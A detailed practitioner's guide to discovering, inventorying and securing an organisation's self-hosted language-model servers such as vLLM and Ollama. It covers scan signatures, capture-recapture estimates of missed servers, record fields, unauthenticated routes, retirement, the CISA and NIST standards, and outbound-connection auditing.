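A port scanner sends a machine a SYN packet, which asks to open a TCP connection, and a SYN-ACK in return means that something accepted the request. In *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for exposed model servers in three steps, and getting that reply is only the first. They find a machine that answers on a known default port, send it a web request to see whether the reply matches a particular program, and then request the list of models or similar details. They count a machine as confirmed only if it passes the last step.

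These are some of the signatures they used:

| Program | Default port | Reply to a web request |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 11434 | Text saying that Ollama is running |
| vLLM | 8000 | A "Not Found" error, with "vLLM" elsewhere in the response |
| LM Studio | 1234 | An "Unexpected endpoint" error |
| GPT4All | 4891 | An unusual content type, with "GPT4All" elsewhere in the response |
| Xinference | 9997 | A redirect to `/ui/` |

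If a machine accepts a connection on port 8000 and returns FastAPI's standard "Not Found" error, it could be running any web service, such as a holiday-booking system, because FastAPI is a general framework for building them. It is far more likely to be a model server if it answers a request for `/v1/models` with the name of a language model. The equivalent route for Ollama is `/api/tags`.

Xie and colleagues applied the check to 281.9 million devices at the edges of IPv6 networks and confirmed one exposed Ollama server. They warn that this doesn't mean such servers are rare, because most of these devices are routers and gateways, which seldom run models. We also can't calculate an error rate for port scans from this result, because the researchers don't report how many devices passed only the first step.

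An older study measured that step, though not for model servers. *LZR* (Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric, 2023) scanned 37 ports in 2019 and tried the expected protocol on every machine that returned a SYN-ACK. Depending on the port, between 14% and 96% of those machines never completed the exchange. Some were running a different service. For others, a firewall or a device that protects against floods of traffic had answered on behalf of a service that did not exist. A company network has fewer such devices than the internet, but a single one in front of a subnet can make every address appear to have port 11434 open.

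Different programs also share default ports. In Hou and colleagues' catalogue, vLLM, Ray Serve and FastAPI all use 8000, while llama.cpp and Open WebUI, a chat interface, both use 8080. Hou and colleagues looked for GPT4All on port 8080, but the IPv6 study looked on 4891, so a list of default ports needs checking against the software's current documentation.

A scan can also make the opposite error and miss a real server because its port was changed. Izhikevich and colleagues found only 3% of web (HTTP) services on port 80, their standard port, and many of the Ollama servers that Censys counted weren't on the default, 11434. An internal scan can avoid this by trying every port. For 2,000 live machines with 65,535 TCP ports each, that takes about 131 million probes, or under four hours at 10,000 per second. The scanner should then send the model-server checks to every port that answers web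 requests.

Free tools automate those checks. Julius, from the security company Praetorian, identifies a service without sending it a prompt, but it needs another tool to find the open ports first. It can also misidentify services. Release notes from Praetorian (2026) describe a rule for one model server that had matched every FastAPI application, an error that adds nonexistent model servers to the inventory. Praetorian's *Julius v0.2.0* also reports that the Ollama check had matched SGLang and KoboldCpp, two other model servers that imitate Ollama's interface, until the developers required a field called "families" in the model list. An SGLang server mistaken for Ollama still appears in the inventory, but its owner may then apply the wrong security updates.

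The same release fixed five checks that had silently failed over HTTP/2, a newer version of the web protocol. A search team should therefore test its scanner on a known server, in each configuration the organisation uses, before trusting a scan that finds no servers.

A server with good access control may also fail the last step. For example, a vLLM server with an API key set refuses requests for `/v1/models` from anyone without the key. Researchers counting unauthorised access, as in the IPv6 study, can reasonably leave that server out, but an inventory has to include it. The team should therefore keep every machine that resembles a model server but refuses to list its models, and ask the owner about it. Changing a server's headers doesn't hide it completely, because the software and hardware behind a model leave small numerical traces in the text it generates, as *Fingerprinting Inference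 Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows. Detecting those traces requires sending prompts, which an internal search rarely needs to do.

### Servers that listen only to their own machine

A scan from another machine can't find an Ollama server that still has its default local address. It also can't find a vLLM server that uses a Unix domain socket, a kind of address that only programs on the same machine can use, instead of a network port. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, vLLM ignores its host and port settings when an operator gives it a socket. The practical way to find both kinds of server is to use data collected on the hosts themselves.

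These servers belong in the search because they can still download models and another program can make them available to outsiders. Ollama's documentation explains how to put the web server Nginx in front of a local Ollama, so that callers connect to port 80. A scan then finds what looks like an ordinary website, and the scanner must request the model list to identify Ollama. If Nginx hosts several sites at the same address, the scanner may also need to request the right one by name.

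The documentation gives similar instructions for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel. These services let outsiders reach a local program through a connection that the machine opens to the tunnel provider. No inbound port needs to be open, so a port scan may miss a model server that outsiders are using. The connection to the provider can appear in DNS and flow logs, and the tunnel program can appear in host data.

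### Permission to scan

Scanning can disrupt equipment. *Online Discoverability and Vulnerabilities of ICS/SCADA Devices in the Netherlands* (2020) notes that some industrial control devices reboot when they receive certain kinds of scan. To avoid technical, legal and ethical problems, the study used existing data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, instead of doing its own scanning. *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022) notes that owners of industrial control equipment may rely on purchase records instead. Relying on those records is reasonable for a factory controller, which is unlikely to run a language model, but less so for the ordinary computers beside it.

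Before scanning, the team should get written permission from whoever is responsible for each network. The permission should state the address ranges, times, scan rate, excluded devices and a person to call if something fails. It should also say whether the scanner may request model lists, since that goes further than checking whether a port is open. Owning a laptop doesn't give the organisation permission to scan the home network the laptop connects to, and an address the organisation rented last year may now belong to another customer. The team also needs to check cloud and hosting providers' rules on scanning.

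The people who run the firewalls should know about the scan too, because some security products block an address once they recognise it as a scanner. Every machine behind those products then appears to have no open ports.

### Estimating what is still missing

Suppose search A finds 60 model servers, search B finds 50, and 40 appear in both. Together they have found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 servers. Ecologists use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many animals live in an area. *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture* (Zander, Andrew and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to internet addresses.

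Search A found 40 of the 50 servers in search B, or 80%. If B's servers are typical of all the servers, A also found about 80% of the total. Its 60 servers are then 80% of 75, which leaves about 5 that neither search found. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = (A × B) / both = (60 × 50) / 40 = 75

The formula is slightly biased when the numbers are small, and it fails completely if the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

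N = (A + 1)(B + 1) / (both + 1) − 1 = (61 × 51) / 41 − 1 ≈ 74.9

The correction barely changes the estimate here. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 3, so a 95% range runs from the 70 servers already found to about 81. That range allows only for chance. Standard errors greatly understate the uncertainty when some addresses are easier to find than others, so Zander and colleagues left them out of their two-search results.

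Both formulas assume that the searches are independent, meaning that a server's presence in A doesn't make it more or less likely to be in B. They also assume that each search has an equal chance of finding every server. Model servers rarely meet either condition. Suppose A is a port scan and B is a query of host data. Both work well in the data centre and badly on developers' workstations, which often have local firewalls and no monitoring software. The same 70 servers might then divide like this:

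| Location | Search A | Search B | Both | Found in total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 52 | 45 | 39 | 58 | 60 |
| Workstations | 8 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 40 |
| Combined | 60 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 75 |

Separate estimates for the two groups add up to 100 servers, so about 30 are missing, 28 of them on workstations. The combined estimate of 75 is too low because both searches tend to miss the same machines. Chapman's correction doesn't fix this, as *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* points out for disease reports. Splitting the servers into groups helps, but the workstation estimate depends on a single server that both searches found, and it falls from 40 to 26 with Chapman's formula. The team can safely conclude that it has searched the workstations badly, but it can't tell how many servers remain there.

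Even separate estimates exclude servers that neither search could find. If another 20 servers accept connections only from their own machines, and those machines have no monitoring software, every number in the table stays the same. Zander and colleagues had this problem with servers on private networks, which none of their sources could detect.

The choice of searches therefore matters more than the choice of formula. Cloud listings and cloud invoices make a bad pair because they cover the same known accounts. A port scan and a staff survey also make a bad pair if the team shows people the scan results before asking them. Two searches of different places will share almost nothing, so the estimate will be far too high. In *Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis* (2020), one method found 168 industrial devices and another found 440, with only 2 in common.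 The Lincoln–Petersen formula would turn those 606 known devices into an estimate of 36,960. The two methods detected different kinds of traffic, and the researchers also suspected that some of the 440 were false positives or inactive.

Missed matches also push the estimate up. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists correct matching between sources as a condition for using the method. If search A records host names and search B records IP addresses, the team may fail to match 5 of the 40 servers that both searches found. It would then count 75 servers instead of 70 and estimate a total of 86.

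The organisation also has to stay much the same between the two searches. In the internet study, only 60–70% of addresses overlapped between consecutive scans, partly because addresses change. Running both searches in the same week reduces this problem.

A third search lets you measure whether the first two are related, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. Each known server falls into one of seven combinations, such as "in A and C but not B". A statistical model fitted to those seven counts estimates the eighth, the number of servers that no search found. In the internet study, scans found 524 million addresses, and six other sources raised the count to 714 million. The model's estimate of the true total was at least 950 million, and the researchers thought even that was probably too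 low.

### When to stop and when to repeat

Before starting, the team should decide how many missing servers it can accept in each group of machines. One is a reasonable limit for a data centre with about 60 servers. The team can end a round of searching when every source has covered all the networks and accounts it can reach, every suspicious machine or download has an explanation, and the estimated number of missing servers in each group is within the limit. If two searches share fewer than about ten servers in a group, the estimate is too unstable to use. The team should then add a different kind of source and continue until a new source finds no more servers. By this rule, the search in the example has to continue, especially on the workstations.

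*CISA's Binding Operational Directive 23-01*, a rule from the US cybersecurity agency for federal civilian agencies, provides a useful minimum for repeat searches. According to Forrester's *CISA Releases Directives On Asset Discovery And Vulnerability Enumeration*, it requires each agency to run automated discovery across its whole IPv4 space every seven days and to be able to run it on demand. The requirement took effect on 3 April 2023, and ExecutiveGov (2022) quotes CISA's director urging all organisations to adopt the guidance.

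The directive excludes short-lived assets such as containers, which is a serious gap for model servers. Weekly scans also miss brief trials. A server that runs for only five hours has about a 3% chance of being up when a weekly scan reaches it. Continuously collected Kubernetes records, host data and network logs can reveal such servers.

A workable schedule is to check those continuous records daily, scan all internal networks weekly, and review spending and ask staff quarterly. The team should also search immediately after the organisation acquires a company, opens a cloud account or adds a network, and whenever a serious flaw appears in model-server software. It should repeat the estimate quarterly, or sooner if someone discovers by accident a server that the last round should have found.

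## Keeping the inventory complete and using it

A search gives a list of server addresses that was correct on the day it ran. Within a month, someone will have upgraded a few of those servers and moved another, and an owner may have left without handing theirs over. An endpoint inventory is useful only if someone keeps it current and each entry holds the facts people need to respond to a new flaw or change a firewall rule.

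### What a record should hold

This is an invented record for the server behind the photo-describing chatbot in the first section:

| Field | Example entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of support tools; deputy is the team's on-call engineer | Approving changes and answering at night |
| Purpose | Describes photographs for the staff chatbot | Judging whether a caller or connection makes sense |
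| Address | Machine gpu-07, 10.0.2.20, port 8000; no gRPC port | Matching the record to scans, logs and firewall rules |
| Routes | Gateway forwards only /v1/chat/completions and /v1/models | Knowing what callers can do |
| Software and version | vLLM 0.26.0, image digest sha256:41c7…; script read it on 1 December 2026 | Finding servers with a known flaw |
| Start-up options | API key on, development mode off, no plugins | Knowing which routes exist |
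| Model and file hash | photo-chat-8b, revision 3; linked list of SHA-256 values | Detecting a replaced model |
| Data handled | Staff questions and customer photographs; support team only | Judging how serious a breach would be |
| Cloud identity | Role photo-chat-read, which can read one storage bucket | Knowing what stolen credentials would open |
| Exposure | Internal; only the gateway can connect; tested 1 December 2026 | Deciding what to patch first |
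| Permitted egress | Photo store and internal model store, port 443 | Checking the firewall's allowlist |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | Catching changes nobody reported |
| Removal date | 30 June 2027, unless the owner renews it | Ending trials |
| Last seen | 4 December 2026, by host data and port scan | Spotting entries for servers that no longer exist |

Each recorded version needs a date and a source, because a value that a script read yesterday is more reliable than one the owner typed into a form last spring. The image digest uniquely identifies the exact container image. A label such as "latest" is a poor substitute because it can refer to different software from one week to the next.

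A file hash does the same job for model weights. SHA-256 computes a short value from a file's contents, and changing any part of the file changes the value. If today's hash matches the one recorded when the team approved the model, nobody has altered the file. This check doesn't cover the other files on the server, though. vLLM loads files from its cache directories without checking their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code, so the owner also has to restrict who can write to the cache.

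The data field should list every team that shares the server. vLLM reuses its computation when two prompts begin with the same text, so a caller can test a guess about the start of someone else's prompt by checking whether the reply begins sooner. The documentation cites research in which a faster reply was an almost perfectly reliable sign of a match of only eight tokens. vLLM's developers recommend a separate server for each group that needs isolation. A reader of the inventory can spot a server shared by, say, the legal department and outside contractors only if the record names both.

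The cloud identity entry should name the role and never contain a working key. Even without keys, the inventory is attractive to an intruder because it shows which machines have old software and what they can reach, so the organisation should limit who can read it.

Many organisations already keep a different kind of AI inventory. NIST's *Govern*, part of a playbook for managing AI risks, suggests recording each AI system's documentation, links to source code, incident response plans, data dictionaries and contact details. A system here means something like a whole chatbot, and the suggested details don't include network addresses or permitted connections. One system may use four model servers, and one server may support several systems, so neither inventory can replace the other, but a field that links them is enough. NIST also advises making a specific person or team responsible for maintaining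 the inventory, which is a separate job from owning any one server.

### Why a list of servers is not enough

An inventory that listed only addresses would have one entry for the chatbot server, but that server accepts requests on dozens of routes. The software's version and settings determine whether a stranger can use a given route.

vLLM's API key, which covers only four path prefixes, is a good example. The current documentation lists 21 routes outside those prefixes that need no key, before counting the ones that optional settings add. These are some of the routes that matter most:

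| Route | Needs the key? | What a caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| /v1/chat/completions | Yes | Get answers from the model |
| /invocations | No | Use the same inference functions as the /v1 routes |
| /score, /rerank | No, although /v1/score and /v1/rerank do | Use the model to score or rank text |
| /pause | No | Stop the server from generating text |
| /abort_requests | No | Cancel requests in progress |
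| /update_weights | No | Change the model's weights |
| /version | No | Read the software version |
| /collective_rpc | No; exists only in development mode | Run arbitrary internal methods |

The /update_weights route is part of a mechanism that loads new weights into a running server during training. A call to it may fail if nobody has set up that mechanism, but an operator shouldn't rely on it failing. The /pause route is a more ordinary danger because one request can interrupt the service for everyone.

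The record needs each server's vLLM version as well as its start-up options, because older releases protected fewer routes. In one older edition of the documentation, vLLM's key covers only /v1, and another edition adds /v2 and /inference. vLLM's developers also once listed /inference/v1/generate among the routes an attacker could use without a key, but the current version protects it. Two servers with the same start-up command and key can therefore have different open routes.

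If an operator turns on vLLM's gRPC interface, the server also accepts commands on a second port with no authentication or encryption, and anyone who can reach that port can generate text or pause the engine. Plugins can add routes under any path, and can silently replace a built-in route by using its path. Plugins that add routes load only if the operator names them, so the owner can copy those names into the record.

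The owner can check a server by sending it requests without the key. A GET request, which normally only reads information, is a fairly safe way to test routes such as /pause that accept only POST requests. In vLLM, code 401 means that the request failed the key check, 404 that the route doesn't exist, and 405 that the route exists and the request passed the key check. The owner should try this on a test copy first, then repeat it from an ordinary office computer, which should fail to connect if only the gateway has access. vLLM's developers recommend reviewing `app.routes`, the program's own list of routes, after the server starts to be certain what it offers.

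Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, written for a vLLM-based server, describes the key as basic protection, not a comprehensive security solution. A gateway protects the other routes only if a firewall rule stops callers from bypassing it and calling /invocations directly.

### Ways to keep the record true

Software can fill in each server's address, version and exposure, but only people can supply its purpose, the data it handles and a realistic removal date. Most methods of keeping the inventory current collect one kind of information well and the other poorly.

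Manual registration, usually through a form, is good for collecting the information that people have to supply. It also works for any server, including a workstation under a desk. But it depends on people remembering to register, and almost nobody fills in the form again after an upgrade, so the recorded version numbers are soon wrong.

Teams that define their servers in code can generate inventory records from it. Whenever someone changes the deployment files, a script copies out the address, image digest, start-up options and firewall rules. If the organisation also requires an owner and a removal date in the same files, the script can collect those too. However, the code describes only the setup a team requested, so a record becomes wrong when an engineer logs in and changes a setting by hand. A server that someone started from the command line never gets a record.

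An organisation can also refuse to start unregistered servers. In Kubernetes, admission control checks each request to create or change something in the cluster and can reject it. A policy might require an inventory number on every pod that requests a GPU or uses a known model-server image. It would miss a small model on an ordinary processor, or a plain Python image that downloads vLLM after it starts. A policy that checks only whether the number is present will accept one copied from another server. The policy also doesn't stop pods that were already running when it took effect. Kubernetes can first apply the policy in a warning mode, and a few weeks of warnings will show which teams it would have blocked.

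If firewalls accept connections to model servers only from a mandatory gateway, callers elsewhere can't reach an unregistered server on those networks. This gives teams a reason to register, and the gateway's logs show who still uses each server. But someone who runs a model on a laptop for personal use doesn't need the gateway. The gateway also stores provider keys in one place, which made it a valuable target in the LiteLLM attacks.

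Regularly comparing the inventory with a fresh search catches what the other methods miss. A script matches each search result to a record, preferably by a machine or workload identifier, because IP addresses change. A server that appears in the search but not in the inventory is unregistered. If the versions differ, someone has changed the server without updating its record. A server that appears in the inventory but not in the search may be gone, or the search may have missed it, so the script shouldn't delete its record automatically. Each difference needs a person assigned to resolve it and a deadline, or unresolved differences will soon pile up and people will stop reading the weekly report.

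Comparison also needs more than a port scan, because an open port rarely reveals the version. CISA's *BOD 23-01*, the US directive behind the weekly searches in the previous section, separates asset discovery from vulnerability enumeration. Asset discovery finds which addresses are in use and usually needs no special access. Vulnerability enumeration identifies software versions and missing updates, and CISA wants agencies to do it with privileged credentials or a program installed on the machine wherever possible. For vLLM, a script can also read /version, which answers without a key, so an attacker who reaches the server can read it too.

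For an organisation with a dozen servers, a short form and a weekly comparison are probably enough. An organisation with hundreds should generate the records from deployment code and refuse unregistered servers in its clusters, but it still needs the comparison for servers outside those clusters.

### Retiring a server

When the removal date arrives, the owner either renews the entry with a reason or starts to shut the server down. Gateway logs from the past month will show most of the remaining callers, though a job that runs once a quarter may not appear. Blocking inbound connections for a week before deleting anything can reveal such a job with little disruption, since the owner can reverse the block in minutes.

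The owner has to stop the program and delete its deployment or service definition, because Kubernetes and most Linux service managers can otherwise restart it. The owner then has to revoke the server's cloud role, access tokens and keys, and remove the gateway route and any mirroring rule. The domain name has to be removed too, because a forgotten second domain exposed Optus's customers.

The firewall entries are easy to overlook. If the allowlist still permits 10.0.2.20 to reach the model store when the network team reassigns that address, the new machine inherits the permission. Removing a server from the inventory should therefore trigger removal of its egress rules. A final scan of the old address then confirms that the server is gone.

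The record should stay in the inventory, marked as retired. NIST suggests keeping retired models there for a set period, because a regulator or investigator may ask about them later. If someone discovers in March that an intruder was active in January, the team will need to know what ran on gpu-07 at the time. NIST lists usernames and passwords among the material an organisation may have to preserve, but for a model server it is safer to revoke the credentials and keep a note of what they gave access to.

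### The objection that strict rules drive servers into hiding

A developer who needs a model today but faces a three-week approval can rent a machine with a personal card. The organisation's inventory is then tidier, but its security is worse because the server is in an account the security team doesn't know about instead of a cluster it could search. Guidance from Britain's NCSC gives this objection some support, as it attributes most shadow IT to staff who can't get what they need from approved tools, rather than to malice.

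Slow approval is a problem, but registration can still be mandatory because registering a server and approving its use are separate decisions. Registration can take two minutes. The developer gives an owner, a purpose, the kind of data and an end date, and software fills in the rest. A trial with public data and no outside access can start immediately. Only a server that handles customer records or needs unusual egress has to wait for a person to review it.

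Registration should also give developers something useful, such as a gateway address, fast downloads from an internal model store or access to shared GPUs. People who report an old unrecorded server should get help securing it, because others will not report theirs if the first person to do so loses the server and is reprimanded.

An organisation can test whether its rules are pushing teams to move their servers elsewhere. Before it turns on refusal at deployment, it records how many unregistered servers its searches find on workstations and in unfamiliar cloud accounts. If that number rises over the next few months while fewer turn up on the clusters, teams are probably moving their servers, and the organisation should shorten the registration process before it adds penalties. The searches must stay equally thorough throughout so that the counts are comparable.

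### Using the record on the day of a patch

Suppose the developers of a popular model server announce a serious flaw. The organisation has 70 servers in its inventory and estimates from the overlap between its searches that about 5 more exist.

| Group | Servers | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded version has the flaw | 20 | Patch now |
| Recorded version does not have the flaw | 42 | Nothing, if the record is right |
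| No recorded version | 8 | Check by hand |
| Estimated to be missing from the record | 5 | Nothing until someone finds them |

For 62 of an estimated 75 servers (83%), the record shows immediately whether they have the flaw, and 20 of them (32%) do. If the other 13 are flawed at the same rate, that adds two or three of the 8 and one or two of the 5, for a likely total of about 24. At worst, all 13 are flawed and the total is 33. I don't expect the true figure to be at the low end, since untracked servers don't get updated.

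Those 13 servers need attention quickly, because attackers exploited a flaw in LMDeploy about 12 hours after its publication. At half an hour each, one person needs four hours to check 8 servers, and much longer if the owner field is empty and they must first find out whom to call.

The exposure field determines which servers to patch first. In June, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, which requires US federal civilian agencies to set patching deadlines by risk. The risk depends on whether a machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the deadline for a publicly exposed machine is three days if the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities and attackers can either automate the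 attack or gain total control. Lower-risk cases get 14 or 60 days. If 3 of the 20 flawed servers are open to the internet, the team should start with those.

It should also check them for intruders, because a patch closes the flaw without removing anyone who has already used it. CISA's accompanying guidance sets out a demanding timetable for such cases. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes it as starting when CISA adds the flaw to its list:

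- Within 2 hours, work out whether the flaw needs urgent treatment and which systems it could affect.
- From 2 to 24 hours, preserve evidence that would vanish when a machine loses power, then patch.
- From 24 to 48 hours, look for signs of unauthorised access.
- From 48 to 72 hours, write a report on what happened and what to do next.

A team whose inventory has accurate version and exposure fields has a fair chance of meeting the two-hour target, unlike a team that has to email every department.

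The version field won't cover every flaw. One of the two flaws that the LiteLLM attackers probably used was in the web framework beneath LiteLLM, so searching only for affected LiteLLM versions could have missed other programs built on that framework. Finding those programs requires a list of each server's components. After patching, the team should check the version that the running server reports, because a process started before the patch keeps running the old code.

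Suppose the manual check finds the flaw on 3 of the 8 servers. The head of security can then tell the board, "We have patched all 23 recorded servers on which we found the flaw, and we estimate that about 5 others are missing from our records." She can't truthfully say that every server is safe. The estimate of 5 is weak, since splitting the same searches by location raised it to about 30. The sensible response is to search the network that day for the flawed program and to keep broad egress blocks on whole subnets, which restrict even unrecorded servers.

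### What the main standards ask, and whom they bind

Most of the well-known standards are voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary for everyone. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary for private organisations, but a 2017 executive order directed US federal agencies to use it. The CIS Controls come from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and API9:2023 is an entry in OWASP's list of common security risks in programming interfaces. Only the two CISA directives are legally binding in themselves, and they bind US federal civilian agencies.

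| Standard | What it asks for | Binding on |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, Govern 1.6 | A way to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities | Nobody |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, asset management | Inventories of hardware, software, services and data, and a picture of authorised network communication | US federal agencies, under the 2017 order |
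| CIS Controls 8.1 | Inventories of assets and software, reviewed at least twice a year; weekly handling of unauthorised assets | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| OWASP API9:2023 | A record of every API host, with its environment, version and intended callers | Nobody |
| CISA BOD 23-01 | Asset discovery every 7 days and vulnerability enumeration every 14 | US federal civilian agencies |
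| CISA BOD 26-04 | Continuous tagging of publicly reachable assets, and patching deadlines | US federal civilian agencies |

Govern 1.6 briefly states a goal, and the playbook gives the detail. The playbook recommends an inventory of all models or systems, or at least the high-risk ones, and warns that a partial inventory may not have the value of a full one. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, can reuse some of that work, because NIST matches Govern 1.6 to guidance in the standard's final draft on documenting data, tools and computing resources.

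On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. An organisation that cites Govern 1.6 in a policy should name version 1.0, because the numbering could differ in the final text.

The Cybersecurity Framework is closer to what an operator of model servers needs. One of its asset-management outcomes, ID.AM-03, is an up-to-date picture of authorised network communication, which the permitted-egress field provides. NIST released version 2.0 in February 2024 and was still publishing guides to it in August 2026, including *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026). The version tailored to AI, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), is a preliminary draft. It drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST was still discussing changes in spring 2026, according to its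 *Discussion Essay* (2026).

The CIS Controls set more specific intervals. Beyond the minimum in the table, they call for organisations with more resources to run an active discovery tool daily. Following the Controls can bring a legal benefit even where no law requires it. Ohio, for example, gives businesses that follow a recognised framework such as the CIS Controls a defence in some lawsuits over data breaches.

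API9:2023 describes how forgotten copies cause harm, using the example of a social network that limits how often someone can guess a password-reset code but runs a test version of the same interface without the limit. An attacker finds the test version and guesses codes there until one works. A team that puts a strict gateway in front of its production model server but leaves the test copy open makes the same mistake. OWASP recommends protecting every exposed version and keeping production data out of test systems where possible.

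Besides weekly discovery, BOD 23-01 requires agencies to start sending vulnerability enumeration results to a shared dashboard within 72 hours of completing discovery. If CISA asks about a specific flaw, agencies must be able to start a search within 72 hours and provide whatever results they have within 7 days of the request. BOD 26-04 does not appear to have changed these duties. ExecutiveGov reports that it revoked two older directives, and CISA's announcement names BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 as the directives it improves on.

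BOD 26-04 also requires agencies to continuously identify and tag every asset that outsiders can reach. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) gives the deadline as 180 days, which fell on 7 December 2026. Agencies whose systems don't report automatically to the dashboard must send the information every seven days, and all agencies must confirm their exposed addresses and domain names each quarter. IANS Research also notes that many agencies had blocked the addresses CISA scans from, and the directive requires them to stop. If a firewall blocks the scanner, a scan can come back clean even when outsiders can reach the agency's systems.

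The tagging duty in BOD 26-04 leaves out a server with no password that only the internal network can reach.

IANS Research writes that BOD 26-04 applies to contractors' own systems if they process federal data, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, states that the directive doesn't apply to contractors. The two descriptions are compatible because the directive covers the system, while the agency is responsible for any system that a contractor runs on its behalf and passes the duty on through the contract. A company that runs model servers for a federal agency should therefore read its contract and expect changes to it. Other companies have no duty under either directive. Wiley's lawyers call the patching deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and warn that people may wrongly treat them as a schedule for everyone.

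A machine-learning bill of materials extends an ordinary software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, by adding the model, its hash, its licence and the datasets behind it. CycloneDX, an open standard, has supported this since 2023, and its main rival, SPDX, since 2024. The format doesn't require anyone to produce one, but a customer can demand one in a contract. The operator can use the file to fill in the model fields of a record automatically, and the accompanying software list would help with a flaw like the one beneath LiteLLM. The file describes what a supplier delivered, so the operator still has to record where each copy is running and what it can connect to.

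## Listing the outbound connections a model server needs

Permitted egress is usually the hardest field to fill in on an inventory record, because few owners know everything their server contacts. Much of the traffic comes from libraries they never chose, such as the one that downloads models. To write the list, an owner has to read the documentation, record the server's outbound connections, and then find a reason for each destination.

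### Recording what a server contacts

Documentation can be wrong about whether a server needs the internet. Elastic's *Connect to your own LLM using vLLM (air-gapped environments)* describes a set-up that supposedly needs no outbound access, but the command that starts the server also downloads the model and leaves vLLM's usage reports on. For quick tests, Elastic suggests ngrok, which connects to an outside provider.

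Recording should begin before the server starts, on a machine with an empty model cache. A packet capture or flow log taken outside the machine shows every address it contacts. The DNS log supplies most of the names, which are needed because large sites change their addresses often and share them with other sites. On the machine, the Linux command `ss -tnp` shows which process owns each TCP connection, so the operator can tell vLLM's traffic from a backup program's. For model downloads, Hugging Face's *Environment variables* describes the setting HF_DEBUG=1, which makes Hugging Face libraries log every request they send.

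Listening sockets can be mistaken for outbound connections in these listings. In a listing from the forum thread *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, vLLM's engine core listens on port 55381. A reply describes such sockets as internal and not exposed to outsiders, but the asterisk beside the port number means the process accepts connections on every interface. The port therefore needs an inbound rule, not an entry in the egress list.

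After the first start, the owner should restart the server with a full cache, send it every kind of request it handles, and keep recording for a week. An hour is too short because the gateway may run on the same machine, and NGINX's *Product telemetry* describes a gateway component that reports to its maker only once every 24 hours. The recording should include the restart because TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, sends a periodic report every ten minutes but stops after 1,000 per session, or just under seven days. A recording that begins in the second week after a restart would show none of these reports, although they resume at the next restart. The machine should be configured normally because TensorRT-LLM also turns reporting off when it detects an automated build or test system.

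tianpan.co, a practitioner's blog, recommends running the system with all egress blocked and watching what breaks. It puts the number of unknown dependencies that most teams find at between five and fifteen. The blog gives no data for that figure, which covers a whole AI system with its evaluation and monitoring tools, so a single model server may have fewer. The test is still worth doing, but it reveals only the connections whose failure somebody notices. vLLM ignores a failed usage report unless debug logging is on. The owner therefore has to read the log of blocked connections as well as look for errors.

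### The usual connections

| Connection | When it occurs | Can the owner remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer downloads | First start, or when someone requests a new model | Yes, by using an internal store |
| Checks for newer model files | Every start, even with a full cache | Yes |
| Container images | When a machine lacks the image it has to run | Replace with an internal registry |
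| Software version checks | When a command-line tool or desktop app runs | Usually |
| Usage statistics | At start, then often every ten minutes | Yes |
| Licence or account checks | Usually at start, in some commercial packages | Depends on the vendor |
| Name resolution | Before connecting to a named host | Rarely; use an internal resolver |
| Time | At intervals, all day | No; use an internal time server |
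| Logs | Continuously | No; use an internal collector |
| Metrics | Often every minute or less | Yes, if the monitoring system fetches them |
| Object storage | At start for weights; during requests for media | Keep only the stores it uses |
| Traffic between GPU nodes | From start to shutdown, if one model spans several machines | Only by fitting the model on one machine |

**Model files.** Hugging Face's download function checks online for a newer version of each file, even when every file is cached. Only HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 prevents these requests. The library then uses cached files and raises an error if one is missing.

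The check can stop a server from starting. In the forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, an operator downloaded a model, cut the internet connection and found that vLLM would not start properly. Its log showed repeated failures to retrieve the list of model files. Hugging Face's library falls back to the cache when a check on a file times out, by default after ten seconds, but that evidently did not help in this case. Setting HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 fixed the problem. The operator added that the model's ordinary name still worked, without the full path to the cached copy.

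If a user is logged in, Hugging Face's library also sends the access token with these requests by default, even for public models. Setting HF_HUB_DISABLE_IMPLICIT_TOKEN=1 limits the token to write requests, but a model server with a local copy of the model doesn't need a token.

**Usage statistics.** vLLM sends a report when it starts and another every ten minutes. The first includes the cloud provider, processor, memory, GPUs, model architecture and vLLM version. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* describes the data as anonymous and not sensitive, but an organisation that keeps its hardware confidential may disagree. It can read what its server has collected in `~/.config/vllm/usage_stats.json`. Setting `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` or creating a file named `do_not_track` in the same directory turns the reports off.

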